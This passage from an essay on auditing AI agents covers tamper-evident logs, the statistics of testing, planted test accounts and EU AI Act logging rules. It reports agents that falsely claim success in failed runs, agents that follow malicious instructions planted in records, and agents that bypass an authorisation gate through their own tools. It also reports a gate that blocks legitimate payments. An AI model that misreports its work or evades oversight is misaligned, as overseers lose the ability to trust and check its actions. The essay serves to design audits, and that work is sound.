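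If the search had returned only account 20417, with no count, the agent might have closed the right account by luck. The list of candidates would let an auditor see that. The rule needs a number so that the auditor can judge the closure by the rule in force at the time, since the company may tighten it later. The account number appears in both the evidence and the outcome, so the auditor can check that the agent closed the account it had verified.

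Software has to write these entries from the tool calls and the server's replies, because agents' own reports are unreliable. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) tested 16 models on tasks in simulated everyday apps and checked the results against the apps' databases. In failed runs, agents still claimed success in their final message 81 per cent of the time on average, and 88 per cent when the researchers planted four kinds of hazard in the apps.

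One of those hazards was an error message that did not show whether a change had gone through. When it was tested on its own, agents made a mistake in about half of the runs, for example by resending a change that had already gone through. This may be harmless when the change closes an account, but a repeated refund pays the customer twice. The outcome entry should therefore come from a fresh lookup after the action.

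### What a signed receipt proves

An auditor also needs to know that nobody has altered the record. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gate that runs on a separate machine from the agent and keeps a log that is hard to change without being noticed.

Each user has a secret key, and the gate holds a copy. The user's software uses the key to calculate a code from the user's identity, the session, the time, a single-use number and a hash of the message (a short fingerprint that changes if the message does). The gate repeats the calculation and accepts the message only if the codes match, the time is within five minutes of its own clock and the number is new. The agent must then attach the identifier of the latest verified message to every tool call, so the gate can apply that user's permissions.

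The gate logs every decision, including refusals. Each row has a hash calculated from its own contents and the previous row's hash. If someone edits row 500, its contents no longer match its hash, and recalculating the hash breaks the link to row 501. The gate also issues a QR code as a receipt for each message it accepts. On average, 94 per cent of receipts could still be verified across eight test conditions, including compression, screenshots and cropping.

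The receipt covers the customer's message but not the account the agent closed. If the agent had closed account 31188 instead, Reyes's receipt would still be valid. The log would contain the wrong account number, but the gate would have allowed the closure if the company's policy permitted it. Kodathala acknowledges that the gate can't determine whether a permitted action is a good one.

Neither the receipt nor the log protects Reyes against the company. Because the gate has a copy of his key, it could produce a valid code for a message he never sent. Signing with a private key that only he holds would prevent this. Someone with full control of the log could also rewrite it and recalculate every hash. An outsider could detect that only if the company had regularly deposited the latest hash somewhere it could not alter.

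The log also misses any call that doesn't go through the gate. When Kodathala left two agent programs with their own tools for running commands and browsing the web, the model used those tools and never went through the gate.

Even a genuine log entry may not identify the agent. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6 per cent of organisations run agents on shared API keys. If ten agents share a key, the key doesn't show which of them closed an account.

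The list of candidates contains another customer's details, which raises a privacy problem. Kodathala's gate can erase the contents of old rows but keep their hashes, which leaves the chain intact. After that, an auditor can confirm that a decision took place but can no longer see the other Daniel Reyes's details, so the company should audit the rows before erasing their contents.

### Thirty thousand trials

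Kodathala tried 25 forged receipts, and the check rejected all of them. At 95 per cent confidence, 25 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 11 per cent, so the case for the receipts depends on the mathematics behind the codes. An agent's choice of account has no such mathematics behind it, so evidence that the choice is reliable has to come from testing.

Suppose the company wants to show that its agent picks the wrong account less than once in 10,000 closures. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The company needs enough trials that an agent with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would get through without a mistake at most 5 per cent of the time:

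0.9999<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

A useful approximation is 3/*p*, which gives 30,000 trials. If the company allows one error, it needs about 47,400 trials, and if it allows two, about 63,000. It has to choose the number of allowed errors in advance, because extending the test after each error until the result looks acceptable makes it easier for a bad agent to pass.

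Good agents often fail the test that allows no errors. An agent that is wrong once in 20,000 closures, half the permitted rate, has about a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a mistake.

The company can't get 30,000 independent trials by running 100 copies of one model on 300 test accounts. All the copies have the same weights, which is why Otsuka and colleagues treat them as one identity at the level of the model. An account record confusing enough to mislead one copy will probably mislead most of them. Models vary their answers at random, but the newest ones nearly always acted when Zhao and colleagues hid a second matching record.

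Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per account and *ρ* is the correlation between two runs on the same account. For 100 runs on each of 300 accounts, this gives roughly:

| Correlation between runs | Equivalent independent trials | Error rate ruled out if there are no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
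| 0.1 | 2,750 | Above 1 in 920 |
| 0.5 | 590 | Above 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 300 | Above 1 in 100 |

If a test produces no errors, the company can't see whether errors cluster, so it can't estimate the correlation. The cautious approach is to count each account only once, regardless of repeats. Lia and Dipta did something similar. They had 202,290 runs, but to calculate the uncertainty in their averages they resampled the 618 underlying tasks, keeping all versions of a task together. Even 618 may overstate the number of independent tasks, since they came in groups of three from 206 scenarios.

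Using several different models helps only with errors that come from the model, not with those that come from a shared register.

### Finding errors sooner

An auditor can save time by planting test accounts that share a customer's name, such as a second Daniel Reyes. Suppose that one request in 500 comes from a customer with a namesake, and the agent picks the wrong account in 5 per cent of those cases. It would then make this error in one of every 10,000 requests on average. An auditor would have to watch 30,000 ordinary requests to expect three such errors, but only 60 planted cases. If the agent handled 59 independent planted cases without a mistake, the auditor could rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, an error rate above 5 per cent when there is a namesake.

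The tau-bench experiment with two customers who shared a name and zip code was a test of this kind. The method covers only the kinds of confusion the auditor thinks to plant, and calculating the overall figure also requires knowing how common namesakes are. On a live system, the planted account must belong to nobody, and the gate must intercept the closure before it takes effect.

Lia and Dipta's rules for planting hazards are a good guide here. The agent must be able to find the hazard and have a plausible reason to act on it. Acting on it must be a real violation, and the agent must already have the information it needs to decline. They also ran every task without the hazard, to separate failures caused by the hazard from failures caused by the task's difficulty.

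They also recorded whether the agent ever saw the hazard, which made a large difference to some results. With all four hazards present, agents followed malicious instructions planted in records in 10 per cent of all runs, but in almost 20 per cent of the runs where they had read those instructions. For planted namesakes, an auditor should report both rates but still treat failure to look as a fault, because an agent that closes the wrong account after never opening the second page of results has failed to identify its target.

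Near misses also give an earlier warning than errors. A near miss occurs when the gate refuses a wrong closure, for example because the bill amount belongs to a different account. If the gate catches 95 per cent of wrong choices, an agent that gets one wrong closure past it in 10,000 must have attempted 20. The company would then see about three near misses in the first 1,500 closures. It could also search for closures that staff reverse and then repeat on another account, much as hospitals search for drug orders that doctors cancel and re-enter for a different patient.

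When the number of near misses falls, either the agent has improved or the gate has begun to catch fewer of its mistakes. An auditor can tell which by planting namesakes, because the auditor then knows how many wrong choices the gate should have caught.

The company should measure calibration separately for each class of action. Suppose an agent states 99 per cent confidence in each of 10,000 actions. It is right in 99.2 per cent of the 9,900 reversible ones but only 80 per cent of the 100 irreversible ones. Overall it is right 99 per cent of the time, so its confidence looks accurate, yet it has made 20 irreversible mistakes. But the most important class is often the smallest, and a hundred irreversible actions without an error would rule out only an error rate above about 3 per cent.

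An auditor can't find every error by checking closures against the company's own database, because the database may be wrong. For a random sample of closures, the auditor should compare the logged evidence with a source outside the database, such as the signed contract or a phone call to the customer. If the agent misread a correct record, the company needs to change the agent or the gate. If the record itself was wrong, as at Minab, the company needs to correct the database.

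### Counting needless stops

An audit that counted only wrong-target errors would pass an agent that never closed any account. Lia and Dipta guarded against this by confirming that an agent that did nothing would fail every task. In live work, the gate should write a record whenever the agent stops or asks, with the same entries for candidates and evidence. A reviewer can then sample these records for needless stops, where the agent already had enough evidence to identify the account.

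Kodathala measured both kinds of mistake on simulated banking tasks. The gate blocked all seven calls that would have served an attacker but also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. That cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100 to 80 per cent for both models tested. The test was small, and no attack succeeded against either model even without the gate, so the results are better evidence that the gate blocks legitimate work than that it prevents successful attacks.

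The company should also measure errors as a share of closures rather than requests. If an agent receives 1,000 requests, stops 900 times and closes one wrong account among the other 100, its error rate is 0.1 per cent of requests but 1 per cent of closures. The rate per request would fall if the agent stopped more often, even if its closures were no more accurate.

To compare two agents, the company can weight each kind of mistake by what it costs.

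### Investigating civilian harm

Armed forces also have to look for errors that nobody inside the organisation reports. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to do this more systematically. According to Just Security, the plan set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and put staff in the major commands to assess civilian harm. It also included a shared database of incidents and "red teams" to challenge mistaken identifications.

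Early in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked senior commanders which of three cuts to the programme they preferred. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that none chose to abolish it. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification". Hegseth's department cut the programme anyway. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, and that the Pentagon abandoned the database. In August 2026 the department was considering restoring part of the programme.

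In May 2026 the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said he was aware of one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions used in the war with Iran. He was counting open investigations, so the resulting ratio of less than 1 in 10,000 is not an error rate. The monitoring group Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in which civilians were reportedly harmed. The Intercept also reports that the centre's remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the strike on the school in Minab.

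The Pentagon's count of civilian deaths for 2025 is probably too low as well. The Pentagon acknowledged 153, excluding people killed in its strikes on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Airwars tracked reports of at least 224 civilian deaths from that spring's campaign in Yemen alone. Some of those reports may be mistaken, but a force with few investigators and no shared database will miss many real deaths. A company that learns of wrong closures only from complaints will also undercount them.

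The centre has also been developing an AI assistant, which reportedly cut the time to produce civilian assessments by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. That could free the few remaining staff for other work, but the figure doesn't measure whether the assessments were accurate.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

European law will require logs from some AI systems. Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For remote biometric identification, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists the minimum contents:

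- when each use began and ended;
- the database that the system searched;
- the input that led to a match;
- the people who verified the result.

This is a partial legal model for an agent's action record. It requires a record of the source of the evidence and who approved the match, but not of the other candidates, the threshold or what happened to the person afterwards. Because it covers only inputs that led to a match, an auditor could not use these entries to count the people the system should have matched but didn't.

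The logging duty applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The first group originally had to comply by August 2026. The European Union extended both deadlines in the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites delays to technical standards and to the national bodies and procedures for checking compliance.

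Many agents that take irreversible actions will fall outside these rules. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas. The rules would probably cover an agent that assesses loan applications, but not one that only pays invoices or deletes storage volumes.

Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. BAUER GROUP's compliance manual, *Record-Keeping*, gives the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. An agent that takes 100 irreversible actions a day produces about 18,000 records in six months, so a company that deleted each record as soon as the law allowed would never have 30,000 to examine.

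### Who audits

A company that audits its own agent can see everything but has an interest in a good result. An outside auditor is more independent but may depend on what the company chooses to supply. Even an internal watchdog with legal powers can have this problem. In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the committee in charge of the civilian harm plan had no reliable way to track progress, because the commands reported their own progress (DoD OIG, 2026). The Joint Staff replied that it had verified those reports. The inspector general could not access the tracking tool to confirm this, and officials said its data was too poor to support conclusions anyway.

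The inspector general nevertheless used other evidence to establish that the department had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives by the September 2025 deadline. It also found that the commands still needed common standards for positive identification. But it could only recommend changes, and its recommendations remained unresolved when it published the report.

Besides getting a copy of the log, an auditor of AI agents should therefore choose which closures to examine, read the customer database directly and see the tool results exactly as the agent received them. To plant namesakes, the auditor needs permission to add test records without telling the team that runs the agent. The auditor, or another outsider, should also hold the deposited hashes, since the company could otherwise replace them along with the log.

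In the EU, national market surveillance authorities are the public enforcers for high-risk systems. They gained their powers on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report (2026) notes that enforcement can begin in practice only once a country has set up its authority. For most other agents, the company must decide whether to allow an outside audit.

The other Daniel Reyes has the strongest reason to report a wrong closure, but he may not learn of it until his bills stop arriving. Before every closure, the company could write to the account holder using contact details it had before the request. If he replied that he had not asked to close anything, the company would catch the wrong-target error before closing his account.
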